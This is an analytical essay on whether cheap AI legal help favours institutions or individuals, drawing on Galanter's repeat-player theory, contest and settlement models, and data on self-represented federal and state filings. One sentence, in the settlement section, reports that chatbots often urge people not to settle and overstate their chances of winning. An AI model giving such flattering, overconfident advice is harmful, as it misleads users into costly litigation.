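# Whether AI assistance favours powerful or ordinary actors in using and exploiting rules

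## Rules, loopholes and why experienced parties tend to win

AI assistance with rules means using a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, to find out what rules require and to draft the claims, appeals or contracts that rely on them. Both sides of a dispute can now do this. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for a scan can have a model explain the policy clause and write an appeal letter in a few minutes, and the insurer can write its refusals with the same kind of software. The same is true of tenants and landlords, and of taxpayers and tax authorities. Work that used to take a lawyer or a free weekend now takes little time or money, both for the person who rarely does it and for the organisation that does it all day. It is not obvious which of them benefits more, and most of the reasons for expecting either answer are older than AI.

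A rule system is a body of rules and the institution that applies them, such as a court, tax authority, insurer or benefits office. The adjudicator is whoever decides a dispute, such as a judge or an agency officer. People use rule systems in three ways. They claim what the rules grant, as when a low-paid worker applies for a tax credit. They contest decisions, as when a tenant fights an eviction. They also exploit loopholes, which are uses of a rule that fit its wording but defeat its purpose.

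Powerful and ordinary actors both claim what rules grant them and exploit loopholes. A finance company that sues over an unpaid loan is claiming what its contract grants. Loopholes are more often associated with the rich, and many examples support that association. Galanter's *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (1974) describes how American consumer lenders rolled old debts into new loans so that an exception in bankruptcy law would cover them. Borrowers often came out of bankruptcy still owing the whole sum. Individuals can exploit rules in a similar way. Nichols and Zeckhauser's *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) models a capable worker who deliberately earns less to qualify for a benefit meant for people who cannot earn more.

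### Galanter's argument

Marc Galanter, an American legal scholar, wanted to know when litigation can make a society more equal, and he began with the parties rather than the rules. A repeat player, such as an insurer or a prosecutor, is a party that meets the same rules many times. A one-shotter, such as an accident victim or a person whom a creditor sues once, meets them rarely. Galanter treated these as the ends of a scale. A party is at the repeat-player end if it has many similar disputes over time, a small stake in any one of them and enough money to pursue its long-term interests. A one-shotter's claim is usually either so large, relative to what the person owns, that losing would be ruinous, or so small that pursuing it costs more than it could bring in. Galanter thought that most litigation consists of repeat players bringing cases against one-shotters.

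He listed nine advantages of repeat players. Some come from experience. A repeat player knows what records to keep, usually wrote the contract, and has specialists on hand, so starting a new case takes it little work. AI most plainly helps one-shotters here, because much of their work in starting a case is learning the rules and how to argue under them.

Repeat players can also take risks that people with a single case can't. An injured driver with an even chance of winning $100,000 in court may well settle for $30,000, because she gets only one try and can't risk ending up with nothing. For an insurer with a thousand such claims, only the average matters, and that is $50,000 per claim. The driver gives up $20,000 because she has only one case, and a better letter does little to change that.

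The least intuitive advantage is the ability to "play for rules". A repeat player cares about future cases as well as the present one, so it will give up money in one case to gain a better precedent (a decision that guides later ones) or avoid a worse one. Galanter illustrated this with a study of American car manufacturers and the dealers whose franchises they had cancelled. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on lawyers in a dispute it could have settled for $10,000. It could settle when the facts favoured the dealer and fight when they did not, so the courts saw a run of cases that suited manufacturers. The dealers mostly wanted the money, so it made sense for each of them to accept a settlement.

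The rest of the list concerns contacts, reputation and follow-through. Court clerks get to know the people who file every week. An insurer that has gone to trial before can credibly threaten to do so again. Repeat players can also spend money to make sure a favourable rule is put into practice, which one-shotters seldom can. Galanter cites a study of Detroit's landlord-tenant court after the law had given tenants new defences, such as the landlord's own breach. Landlords still got everything they asked for in 97% of cases, and tenants raised the new defences in 3%.

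Being a repeat player is not the same as being rich. Galanter's own counterexamples are a repeat player who is homeless, the alcoholic whom the police repeatedly arrest, and a one-shotter who is wealthy, the rich defendant in a criminal trial. One-shotters also have an advantage, because a party with no future dealings to protect can fight as nastily as it likes.

In 1974, Galanter also considered what would happen if people without money got much more legal help, a question similar to the one about AI assistance. He expected lower costs, the end of the expertise gap, more litigation and better results for them. But he thought one-shotters would still have to accept less because of delay and risk, and the extra litigation might make the delays worse. He also thought that even good specialist lawyers could not cancel a repeat player's power to set up the transaction, play the odds and influence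 the rules.

He put more hope in organisation. A lawyer for a New York anti-poverty group had explained that the city's welfare department could buy off a single case, but that a thousand cases at once changed how the department behaved. AI could make it easy to draft the thousand cases, but it is much less clear whether it can provide anyone to coordinate them. One existing answer is to rely on lawyers who are repeat players. Bradt and Rave (2019), in *It's Good to Have the “Haves” on Your Side*, argue that the small circle of lawyers who lead American mass litigation can do for thousands of injured people what none of those people could do alone. Critics reply that those lawyers also deal with the same defendants repeatedly, and may collude with them.

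### What the tests found

Researchers have tested Galanter's theory mostly on appeals, where records are good. Appeals courts uphold most decisions, so a raw win rate flatters whoever won below. Songer, Sheehan and Haire (1999), in *Do the “Haves” Come Out Ahead over Time?*, therefore used a measure called net advantage. It takes a party's success rate when it appeals and subtracts its opponents' success rate when they appeal against it. Their summary of earlier work gives these scores, in percentage points:

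| Court | National government | Business (largest firms excluded where counted separately) | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state supreme courts, 1870–1970 | not applicable | +3.1 | −1.5 |
| US courts of appeals, three circuits, 1986 | +45.1 | +1.6 | −18.2 |
| US Supreme Court, 1953–1988 | +35.9 | −11.9 | −17.4 |
| Canadian Supreme Court | +20.4 | −5.9 | −9.6 |
| Philippine Supreme Court, 1961–1986 | −10.8 (all levels of government) | −9.1 | +13.7 |

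The evidence here fits the theory fairly well, but governments account for most of the effect. In the state supreme courts the stronger party's edge averaged only about 5 points. In the US Supreme Court, results for most kinds of party followed the justices' politics more closely than the parties' resources, and in the Philippines individuals did best. Songer and colleagues' own study, of US courts of appeals from 1925 to 1988, found a large and steady advantage for repeat players with resources, even after controlling for the judges' ideology. Court opinions rarely include details of a party's wealth or experience, so the researchers had to assign strength by category, and they could not fully separate experience from having the law on one's side. But Khan (2015), in *‘To Have and Have Not’*, had data on the actual wealth of litigants in historical American civil courts and found that repeat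 players were richer but that wealth made no difference to who won.

Other studies have looked at why experienced parties tend to win. Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, combined case data with interviews of more than 60 appeals judges and concluded that repeat players hire better lawyers, who contribute independently to their success. Immordino, Oliviero and Vasca (2026), in *Relationship–Specific Capital in Public Decision-Making*, studied Italy's Supreme Court of Cassation from 2017 to 2022, comparing lawyers within the same case and allowing for each lawyer's fixed abilities. A one-standard-deviation increase in a lawyer's past encounters with the same two leading judges was associated with a 5–7% higher chance of full victory, relative to the average. The lawyers they surveyed mostly attributed this to learning how a particular panel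 thinks. If both findings are right, a general-purpose model that writes well closes part of the gap, but knowing the individual adjudicator remains a separate advantage.

All of these figures cover only disputes in which somebody brought a case. Wheeler and colleagues (1987), who produced the state supreme court figures, pointed out in *Do the “Haves” Come Out Ahead?* that repeat players are good at fitting their contracts and conduct to the law, which discourages people with grievances from suing. If someone's account of a deal conflicts with the small print and they give up without suing, the dispute never appears in a dataset of appeals.

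### Friction, and whom it keeps out

Friction is the time, forms, fees and knowledge needed to use a rule, as distinct from being entitled to what the rule gives. Economists have a respectable argument for it. Nichols and Zeckhauser used the word "ordeal" for a pure hassle that a programme imposes on applicants. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from a benefit and another only 10. A procedure that takes 11 units of wellbeing from each deters the second, while the first still gains 89. The office doesn't have to work out who needs the benefit more, because the person who would gain less doesn't apply.

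Restrictions can even leave rightful recipients better off. In another of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, the government caps what recipients may earn at less than they would choose. The cap makes posing as a recipient less attractive to the capable worker, so the government can raise the payment from 1.25 units to 1.575 without tempting him. The genuine recipient gains more from the larger payment than he loses from the cap. For this to work, they say, the restriction must burden impostors substantially more than it burdens the people the programme is for.

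Research on administrative burden suggests that hassle in practice often fails this condition. Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the costs into learning costs (finding out that a benefit exists and who qualifies), compliance costs (forms and documents) and psychological costs (stress and stigma). They argue that the least advantaged people face more of these costs and have fewer resources to deal with them. Herd, Hoynes and colleagues (2023), in *Administrative Burden as a Mechanism of Inequality in Policy Implementation*, go further and call burdens a key source of inequality as well as a consequence of it.

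In the ordeal example, suppose that the form is a burden of 120 units for the applicant who would gain 100, because she is ill and cannot get hold of her records, and 5 units for the applicant who would gain 10. The form then keeps out the applicant who would gain more. Some of the evidence that Herd and Moynihan collect fits this picture. Nearly everyone eligible for Social Security or Medicare, the big universal American programmes, receives them, against about 65% for food stamps and 30 to 60% for unemployment insurance. In one experiment, helping families fill in the federal student-aid form raised college enrolment by 29%. Those students already had a good claim to aid, but they or their parents had been stuck on the form.

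Cheap AI removes much of the hassle of making a claim, and the two views predict different results. If hassle deterred weak claims, the claims that AI adds should fail more often than earlier ones did, and whoever pays may respond with tighter rules or new hurdles. If hassle deterred people who were poor, ill or busy, the added claims should succeed about as often as before and come disproportionately from those groups. Both views may turn out to be true, in different rule systems.

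AI also removes friction unevenly. Eyal and Herlitz list long waits, travel and form-filling as typical ordeals in health care, and a language model helps only with the forms. It does nothing for people who don't apply for a benefit because they have never heard of it. Friction can also protect people from institutions. A landlord may ignore a small breach because enforcing the lease would cost more than it is worth, and a tenant may put up with a broken boiler for the same reason. Cheaper drafting gives both less reason to let the matter go.

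### What would count as an advantage

AI could help ordinary people on one measure and hurt them on another, so the choice of measure matters. An entry effect is a change in how many people start a claim, as distinct from how hard each side fights or how often claims succeed. The growth in American lawsuits filed without lawyers is the obvious place to look for one. For people who are sued, the equivalent is answering the suit at all. Entry has to be counted on both sides, because ten thousand new tenant complaints would be weaker evidence that AI favours tenants if landlords had also filed a hundred thousand new evictions.

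Success rates are the most familiar measure and the easiest to misread, because they can fall while the number of winners rises. If 100 people claim and half succeed, 50 win. If AI brings the number of claims to 300 and the success rate drops to 30%, 90 win. Success also depends on how the opponent responds. Economists study this with the contest model, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort spent.

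A third measure is the money transferred, since a party can win and still not collect. Galanter cites a survey of 195 people who had won cases in two Manhattan small claims courts. Only half of those with a court judgment collected it, while people who had settled collected in 82% of cases. What each side spent on the dispute should also be counted, because a claimant who wins $500 after $400 of effort has not gained much.

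The measure that takes longest to show up is whether the rules themselves change, and in whose favour. *A Classic at 25*, a retrospective on Galanter's article, distinguishes success in court from the influence that the wealthy have through lobbying or through lawyers who find gaps in statutes. A party can try to change rules it is losing under, or to keep friction it profits from. Herd and Moynihan describe return-free filing, under which the tax authority fills in the return and the taxpayer only checks it. By one estimate it would work for about 40% of American taxpayers. California tried a version, and its users liked it. Intuit, which sells tax-preparation software, spent $13 million on federal lobbying while opposing the idea, and a further million against a candidate for state office who supported it. After that, other states stopped calling the scheme's designer to ask how it worked.

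## What happens when legal work becomes cheap for both sides

A person has reason to bring a claim only if the expected gain exceeds the cost of claiming, which is the entry condition. Suppose a landlord keeps a $1,200 deposit and the tenant thinks she has a 60% chance of getting it back, so her expected gain is $720. If the forms, the fee and a morning at a hearing cost her $800, she lets it go, but if they cost $300, she claims. Hiring a lawyer rarely helps someone meet the entry condition in a small dispute, since *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (Arbel, 2025) puts the cost of a common American dispute at between $2,754 and $6,370.

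AI reduces the tenant's $800 cost, but it also reduces what the landlord spends on resisting her, and her 60% chance of winning depends partly on how hard he resists. Models of the decision to file mostly leave out the landlord's response, while models of litigation spending focus on it, and the two kinds of model differ on who gains.

### Filing alone, hiring a lawyer or giving up

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, adapt an idea from household economics, that people can make for themselves some of what they could buy. A potential litigant can pay a lawyer, or do the legal work herself and choose how much effort to put in. More effort improves her expected result, but each extra hour helps less and is more of a burden than the last. She files if the better of these two options is worth more to her than doing nothing. She hires the lawyer only if the price is less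 than the value to her of the better result plus the effort saved.

AI makes it easier and more productive for people to do their own legal work, so a lawyer becomes worth less to them. If a lawyer who charges $3,000 used to be worth $3,200 to someone, and AI reduces that value by $500, she now represents herself. Shah and Levy call people like her switchers. The other group, entrants, previously found it worthwhile neither to hire a lawyer nor to represent themselves, but now find it worthwhile to represent themselves.

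*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) models the same choice using thresholds in claim size. Suppose a lawyer costs $5,000 and wins 60% of the time, while a person without a lawyer wins 30% of the time and puts in drafting effort worth $1,500. People with claims below $5,000 then give up, those with claims between $5,000 and about $11,700 represent themselves, and those with larger claims hire the lawyer. If AI cuts the drafting effort to $300, people do best to represent themselves on claims between $1,000 and about $15,700.

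Entrants and switchers both benefit, but a researcher who counted only wins would conclude that AI had helped entrants and hurt switchers. Someone with a $3,000 claim used to get nothing and now expects $600. Someone with a $12,000 claim used to hire the lawyer and expect $2,200, and now expects $3,300 without one. He is $1,100 better off even though he wins half as often.

Both models hold the opponent's behaviour fixed. Zhang and colleagues fix the chances of success to isolate the effect of cheaper drafting. Shah and Levy note that lawyers can use AI too, but argue that they gain less from it because their documents were already adequate. They also mention that a language model can tell people about claims they didn't know they had. Arbel gives this more weight. He describes a housekeeper whose employers promised her $600 a week and paid $300. She says they "stiffed" her, but doesn't describe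 this as a breach of contract that leaves them owing her money. A chatbot can make that connection for her. Arbel expects lower costs to bring in abusive suits along with good ones, and doubts that anyone can forecast the balance.

### Two sides spending against each other

The contest model also includes the opponent's legal work. A person and an institution dispute a sum V. The person does x units of legal work at a cost of c₁ each, the institution does y units at c₂ each, and the person's chance of winning is x/(x + y). The person's expected net gain is then V × x/(x + y) − c₁x.

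Each side adds work until the cost of one more unit equals the expected gain from it. The person stops when V × y/(x + y)² = c₁, and the institution stops when V × x/(x + y)² = c₂. Dividing the first equation by the second gives y/x = c₁/c₂, so the person's chance of winning, p, equals c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Multiplying the person's equation by x shows that the person spends V × p × (1 − p), and multiplying the institution's equation by y shows that it spends the same amount. The person's expected net gain is therefore Vp − Vp(1 − p) = V × p².

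Take a dispute over $8,000 in which a unit of work costs the person $3 and the institution $1.

| Unit costs | Person's chance | Each side spends | Person's expected net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 3, institution 1 | 25% | $1,500 | $500 |
| Person's cost halves | 40% | $1,920 | $1,280 |
| Institution's cost halves | 14% | $980 | $163 |
| Both halve | 25% | $1,500 | $500 |

When the cost of legal work halves for both sides, their odds and spending stay the same. The person's work rises from 500 units to 1,000, the institution's rises from 1,500 to 3,000, and the adjudicator has twice as much to read. The odds in this model depend on the ratio of the two costs, so a technology that lowers both by the same proportion doesn't help either side in an existing dispute.

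Cheaper legal work can still help people who have not yet entered a dispute. Suppose a person must first spend $1,000 to learn that a claim exists, find the right forum and pay the fee. The dispute itself is worth only $500 to them, so they stay out. If that first step costs $200, they enter and expect to end up $300 ahead, even though their odds of winning are just as poor. But if only the institution's costs halve, the dispute is worth $163 to the person, who stays out even when the first step costs $200.

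The same calculation applies to someone whom a company sues for $8,000. Ignoring the suit means losing the full $8,000. Fighting it means a 75% chance of owing $8,000, plus $1,500 of effort, for an average loss of $7,500. Fighting therefore saves $500 on average, and a person who would give up more than that to avoid the time and worry of answering will reasonably default. The company also has to decide whether a case is worth starting. With a 75% chance of winning, a contested $400 debt is worth $225 to it after its own effort. If starting a case costs $300, it writes the debt off, and if AI brings that down to $100, it sues.

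In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) distinguish outputs, such as motions and briefs, from outcomes, such as a resolved dispute. They argue that an arms race in which both sides produce more outputs need not make outcomes cheaper. Their main precedent is discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Digital search could have made discovery cheap, but lawyers asked for more documents and overwhelmed each other with them. By one defence lawyers' estimate, they produced more than a thousand pages for every page eventually used at trial. Average litigation costs at Fortune 200 companies, counting only cases with over $250,000 in legal fees, rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. Curl and colleagues concede that the evidence on discovery is thin. Digitisation was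 also not the only change in those years.

### What tips the balance

The formula x/(x + y) treats both sides' work alike. Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* (1988) derives it as a special case of a more general model, in which the judge finds for whichever side seems to have the stronger case after allowing for the facts and for chance. In the general model, a party whose own costs rise still wins less often, but a fall in everyone's costs can now shift the odds towards the party whose extra work loses its value more slowly.

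Cheap legal work may often help the institution more, because it has more material to use. A tenant with one lease and a few photographs has little to add after the third draft, while an insurer can go on to search medical records, earlier claims and past rulings. The person could gain more where the institution's whole position rests on one clause and the person has a long story to document.

Katz's model treats facts as arguments that a party has before anyone does any research. If the facts make each unit of the person's work three times as persuasive as the institution's, they cancel the threefold cost disadvantage, and the person's chance of winning in the example rises from 25% to 50%. Randomness also helps the weaker side. Doubling it in Katz's formula raises the person's chance from 25% to about 37%, so an adjudicator too overloaded to read carefully does not always hurt the weaker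 side.

Katz also shows that higher stakes have the same effect as lower costs, and takes this as formal confirmation of Galanter's claim about repeat players. Suppose losing would cost the institution $24,000 rather than $8,000, because other claimants would rely on the ruling. It then spends $2,160, the person's chance of winning falls to 10%, and the fight is worth only $80 to the person, so hardly anyone would start it. The person can also have the higher stakes. If keeping a home is worth $24,000 to a tenant and the flat is worth $8,000 to the landlord, the odds in the example are even.

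Galanter's car manufacturers also gained by choosing which disputes reached a court. *A Machine Learning Theory Perspective on Strategic Litigation* (2025) models the lower courts as an algorithm that learns from the high court's past decisions. A litigant who chooses which cases reach the high court in effect chooses the training data. Only real disputes can go to court, so a party with ten thousand disputes has far more to choose from than a party with one.

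Katz also assumes that the parties are indifferent to risk, which Galanter's one-shotters are not. The person in the example who comes in for an expected $500 has a three-in-four chance of losing $1,500 of time and money, and many people would refuse that bet.

Institutions also benefit from being able to spread fixed costs over many cases. In the example, halving the institution's unit cost saves it about $1,380 per case in spending and payouts combined. A $500,000 system that achieves this pays for itself after about 363 cases, a number that an insurer reaches quickly and a landlord with two flats never reaches. Zhang and colleagues give the general rule that a company should build a capability itself only if it will use it often enough to cover the fixed cost. Chatbot makers, however, spread their fixed costs over millions of users, so an individual can rent a general tool for very little,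 though she can't rent the institution's records of how earlier claims went.

Institutions may not get cheaper legal work on every matter. In Zhang and colleagues' model, clients forbid their law firms to use AI on a matter when the risk of a mistake, which grows with the matter's value, outweighs the saving. As routine work moves to cheaper providers, expensive firms keep the clients who care least about price, and these firms can charge more while doing less work. The largest American law firms reported 13% revenue growth in 2025 on nearly flat billable hours, which fits this account, although work had been moving to cheaper providers since well before generative AI. If this pattern holds, an individual in a high-value case gets cheaper help while an institutional opponent's costs stay the same.

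### Settling instead of fighting

Most lawsuits end in a settlement, and the contest model gives the range of payments that both sides would accept. In the $8,000 dispute, fighting is worth $500 to the person and costs the institution $3,500 on average, so any payment between those figures leaves both better off. If they split the difference, the person gets $2,000, which makes even a $1,000 cost of entry worth paying. Shavell (2026), in *Settlement of Litigation May Increase or Decrease Deterrence and Social Welfare*, argues more generally that the prospect of settling raises what plaintiffs expect to gain from a lawsuit, and so makes them more likely to sue.

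An institution that expects many such claims therefore has a reason to refuse. If it is known never to pay more than it has to, a claim is worth $500 again and people with a $1,000 entry cost stay out. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guidance for defendants, *AI Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026), warns that paying off weak claims just to avoid the cost of answering them invites repeat and copycat filings, often by the same person. It also suggests seeking legal fees from the claimant where a statute allows it.

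The formal work on AI and settlement uses a simpler model, with a fixed cost of trial for each side. In *AI and the law*, Thompson (2024) compares the least the claimant will accept, which is the expected award less the cost of trial, with the most the defendant will pay, which is the expected award plus the cost of trial. Suppose $20,000 is at stake, the claimant thinks the chance of winning is 70% and the defendant thinks it is 40%. If a trial costs each of them $6,000, the claimant will accept anything above $8,000 and the defendant will pay up to $14,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost to $2,000 each, the claimant wants at least $12,000 and the defendant will pay at most $10,000, so they go to trial. In *Law's Cost Disease*, Abramowicz (2025) also expects tougher bargaining, more trials and fewer payments to settle weak claims. He adds that AI helps much less with courtroom performance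 than with paperwork. An unrepresented person with a good brief may still have to cross-examine a witness.

Cheaper trials also change settlement terms. Curl and colleagues describe the idea that the side with higher costs settles on worse terms as a core premise of litigation economics, and *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) suggests that AI could narrow the gap by giving people affordable early advice. Suppose both sides in the $20,000 dispute think the claimant has a 50% chance of winning, and a trial would cost the claimant $6,000 and the institution $2,000. The middle of the settlement range is $8,000, $2,000 less than the claim is worth on average. If both costs halve, the middle rises to $9,000. The claimant gains from this proportional cut in costs, whereas a proportional cut never helps the claimant in the contest model.

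The disagreement comes from one assumption about how much legal work the parties do once it becomes cheaper. Thompson assumes they do the same work as before and pay less for it. In the contest model, they do twice the work and pay the same, so the bargaining range in the $8,000 dispute still runs from $500 to $3,500, and there is no reason to expect more trials or better settlements. The predictions of more trials and of an arms race can't both be right about the same dispute. An arms race seems likelier in large disputes, where there are usually more documents to search, and cheaper trials seem likelier in small ones, where there are fewer facts to investigate.

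Some people sue only to get a settlement. Thompson borrows a model in which the defendant can't tell a baseless claim from a good one. Filing a baseless claim is profitable whenever it costs less than defending against it, because the defendant would rather settle for an amount in between. AI lowers both costs, so the number of such suits could rise or fall. The $405 fee for filing in an American federal court sets a minimum on the claimant's cost unless the court waives it, while the cost of defence has no similar minimum. However, the model also assumes that claimants give up once the defendant fights, because continuing costs money. If continuing costs almost nothing, they have less reason to give up.

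Rules on who pays the legal costs also matter. In the United States, each side usually pays its own, while under the English rule the loser pays for both. In the $8,000 dispute, with spending fixed at $1,500 a side, a claimant with a 25% chance of winning expects to gain $500 under the American rule and lose $250 under the English one. A claimant with an 80% chance expects to gain $4,900 under the American rule and $5,800 under the English one. But spending doesn't stay fixed, and Gong and McAfee find in *Pretrial Negotiation, Litigation, and Procedural Rules* that making the loser pay raises the stakes of a trial, which increases the use of lawyers.

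AI can also change what each side believes about its chances. *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations* (Gans, 2024) considers a tool that predicts trial results well. When the parties start with different beliefs, one of them buys the prediction and the disagreement goes away, which makes settling easier. Current chatbots seem to have the opposite effect. The Economist's *The rise of vibe lawyering* reports that they often urge people not to settle and overstate their chances of winning. In Thompson's model, a claimant's overconfidence makes a trial more likely even if costs don't change.

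Thompson (2026), in *Hyperlaw*, points out that AI also lets parties write fuller contracts, which leave less to argue about. He is therefore more confident that lawsuits will increase over accidents and other wrongs, where no contract exists, than over contracts. His example is a private sale of a van, in which both parties have a say in the terms. But an insurer or a large landlord writes the contract alone, and the clauses it adds are likely to favour it.

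### Facts that would separate the models

Each of these results depends on an assumption that somebody could check.

| Assumption | Whom it favours | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| AI cuts the person's unit cost by a larger share than the institution's | Person | Claims of similar strength succeed more often |
| AI cuts the cost of starting a claim | Person | More claims for small sums |
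| Both sides do the same work as before, for less | Person, if the person's costs were higher | Spending per case falls and trials become more common |
| The institution cares about later cases | Institution | It spends more than the sum in dispute and rarely settles |
| The institution spreads a fixed cost over many cases | Institution | Its success rate rises with the number of cases it handles |

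The early evidence on the amount of legal work looks more like an arms race. Shah and Levy found that docket entries (the court's log of filings and orders) in the first 180 days of a self-represented case had risen 38% by mid-2025. But docket entries measure activity, while the models differ over spending, which court records don't show.

Cheaper legal work makes success rates harder to interpret because it lets in weaker claims. In the contest model, a claim is worth starting if V × p² exceeds the cost of entry, where V is the claim's value and p is its chance of winning. For an $8,000 claim, a $1,000 cost keeps out anyone with less than a 35% chance, while a $200 cost lets in anyone with more than 16%. The average claim then gets weaker even if AI improves every claim. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that federal complaints which a detector flagged as AI-written were dismissed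 more often than others and won no more often. It suggests that AI adds citations and polish without adding merit, but an influx of weaker claims would produce the same figures. Distinguishing between these explanations requires comparing similar claims brought with and without AI help.

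## Lawsuits filed by people without lawyers

If AI makes it easier to start a claim, more people should start one. American federal courts are a good place to check this because they record whether each party has a lawyer. A person without one is called a self-represented, or "pro se", litigant. Suing alone in federal court is hard because the complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, must show that the court has the power to hear the case and give enough facts to make the claim plausible. Most state courts ask only for an account of what the dispute is about, and state and local courts handle over 90% of American civil cases.

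### How much filing has grown

Shah and Levy used records of about 4.5 million federal civil cases from fiscal 2005 onwards, leaving out prisoners' suits and organised mass litigation. The self-represented share stayed near 11% for almost twenty years, then rose to 16.8% in fiscal 2025. The number of self-represented cases averaged 23,210 a year up to 2022 and reached 41,490 in fiscal 2025. The share rose by about five percentage points between 2023 and 2025 in both of their data sources, which count somewhat differently. OpenAI released ChatGPT early in fiscal 2023.

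| Fiscal year (ends in September) | Self-represented share, courts' annual tables | Self-represented share, case-level records |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 11% | 14.1% |
| 2020 | about 11% | 12.6% |
| 2021 | about 11% | 12.5% |
| 2022 | 11.6% | 14.1% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 14.9% |
| 2024 | 14.5% | 17.1% |
| 2025 | 16.8% | 19.9% |

Or Cohen-Sasson's *The New Pro Se* counts only self-represented plaintiffs, in about 2.8 million cases. Their share averaged 11.33% before ChatGPT and 16.94% after it, and reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. The share had been rising by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT came out, and it rose by about 3 points a year afterwards, with no clear jump at the release. This is what one would expect if people gradually learned what the tool could do.

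Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. In Shah and Levy's figures, cases with only a self-represented plaintiff rose from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases with only a self-represented defendant fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Under the contest model in the previous section, cheaper legal work should also lead more people to answer suits against them instead of giving up. There is no sign of this in federal records, but debt and eviction suits are mostly filed in state courts.

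The additional self-represented plaintiffs could be people who would not otherwise have sued or people who would have hired a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson finds that self-represented plaintiffs filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before, while plaintiffs with lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. Even if all 1,017 of those cases were instead filed without a lawyer, more than half of the extra self-represented cases came from people who would not otherwise have sued. This assumes that filings with lawyers would have stayed level. If they would have grown, more people could have switched to representing themselves.

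Shah and Levy also split 86 types of case into a "simple" and a "complex" group, based on how often people represented themselves before AI. Civil rights (51% self-represented) and foreclosure (31%) are simple, and patents (3%) are complex. The growth was almost entirely in the simple group. The federal courts publish fill-in complaint forms for types that make up 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones, so the simple group contains more of the work that language models do well, which is turning a person's story into an orderly document. But because the groups are based on how often people already went without lawyers, anything else that made self-representation more common, such as falling incomes, might show up in the simple group too.

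Vermont is an unusual but clear example of how this happens. Self-represented filings in its federal court rose from about 45 a year to 1,121 in fiscal 2024. Nearly all of the increase came from people asking the court to order the US immigration agency to decide applications it had left pending, some for two years or more. Members of online groups had noticed that they could sue the agency's director in Vermont, where the court is small and fast, and shared instructions for doing so. One widely read Reddit post told readers to have Microsoft's free Copilot draft the petition and then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

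About a thousand people with one case each, coordinated only through internet forums, chose their court the way a repeat player would, which resembles the thousand simultaneous cases in Galanter's welfare example. Shah and Levy put this type of case in their complex group, so a shared template can matter more than the difficulty of the subject. Leaving out Vermont lowers the 2025 national share by less than half a point. All but six states had more self-represented filings in 2025 than in any year from 2005 to 2022.

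### Finding AI in the complaints

Filing counts don't show who used AI, so Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints at random from each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial program that looks for text written by language models. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023, then 1% in 2023, 3.5% in 2024, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. These complaints come from both lawyers and self-represented people, and lawyers are overrepresented because the archive depends on uploads by lawyers, journalists and researchers. The 18% is therefore not an estimate of how many self-represented people use AI.

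Cohen-Sasson studied only self-represented plaintiffs, using 12,842 complaints in civil rights cases and a mixed category of suits under federal statutes. Complaints were flagged if they ranked high enough on a combined measure of three features of AI prose: even sentence length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so the useful figure is the increase in the flagged share. It rose by 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and by 4.3 points among complaints on court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. Of the flagged free-form complaints, 79.4% came from people whose names had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70.2% of the unflagged ones. This suggests that AI is leading new people to sue, and not just helping habitual litigants to sue more.

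State courts had no comparable measurement until November 2026, when Stanford researchers released *Detection Objection*, a study of four state courts. According to Stanford HAI's summary, *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the share of examined Santa Clara County complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports a similar share for San Francisco and adds that the figures leave out debt collection cases. According to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), the share in Santa Clara rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 for complaints by self-represented people. For complaints by lawyers, it was about a third. Self-represented people in Santa Clara seem to have taken up AI faster than lawyers, but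 many of them now face opponents whose lawyers use it too.

The Stanford researchers also found that one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same set of 2026 complaints, depending on its settings. The range can be this wide because a detector gives a score, and the researcher decides what score counts as AI. *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper about a different detector, adds the fraction of a text that Pangram classifies as AI-written to half the fraction it classifies as AI-assisted, and counts the text as AI if the total is at least 0.5. A complaint classified as 30% AI-written and 20% AI-assisted would score 0.4 and count as human. Shah and Levy would count the same complaint as AI because they count any positive result.

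AI-written text is even harder to detect in specialised writing. Lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and a lot of standard wording, which gives a detector less to go on. Mathematics poses a similar problem. *SnapJudge* (2026) found that Pangram 4 caught only about a third of AI-written proofs when given their text extracted from PDF files.

Researchers can correct for a detector's errors by testing it on documents whose origin is known. Suppose it catches 60% of AI-drafted filings and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If it flags 27% of this year's filings, the true AI-drafted share is (27 − 5) ÷ (60 − 5), or 40%. As known examples of AI drafting, the Stanford researchers used nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found invented citations. They then estimated how many new filings look more like those than like filings from before ChatGPT. People who submit invented citations have used AI carelessly,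 so a filing by someone who rewrote the model's draft may not resemble theirs. The estimate is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

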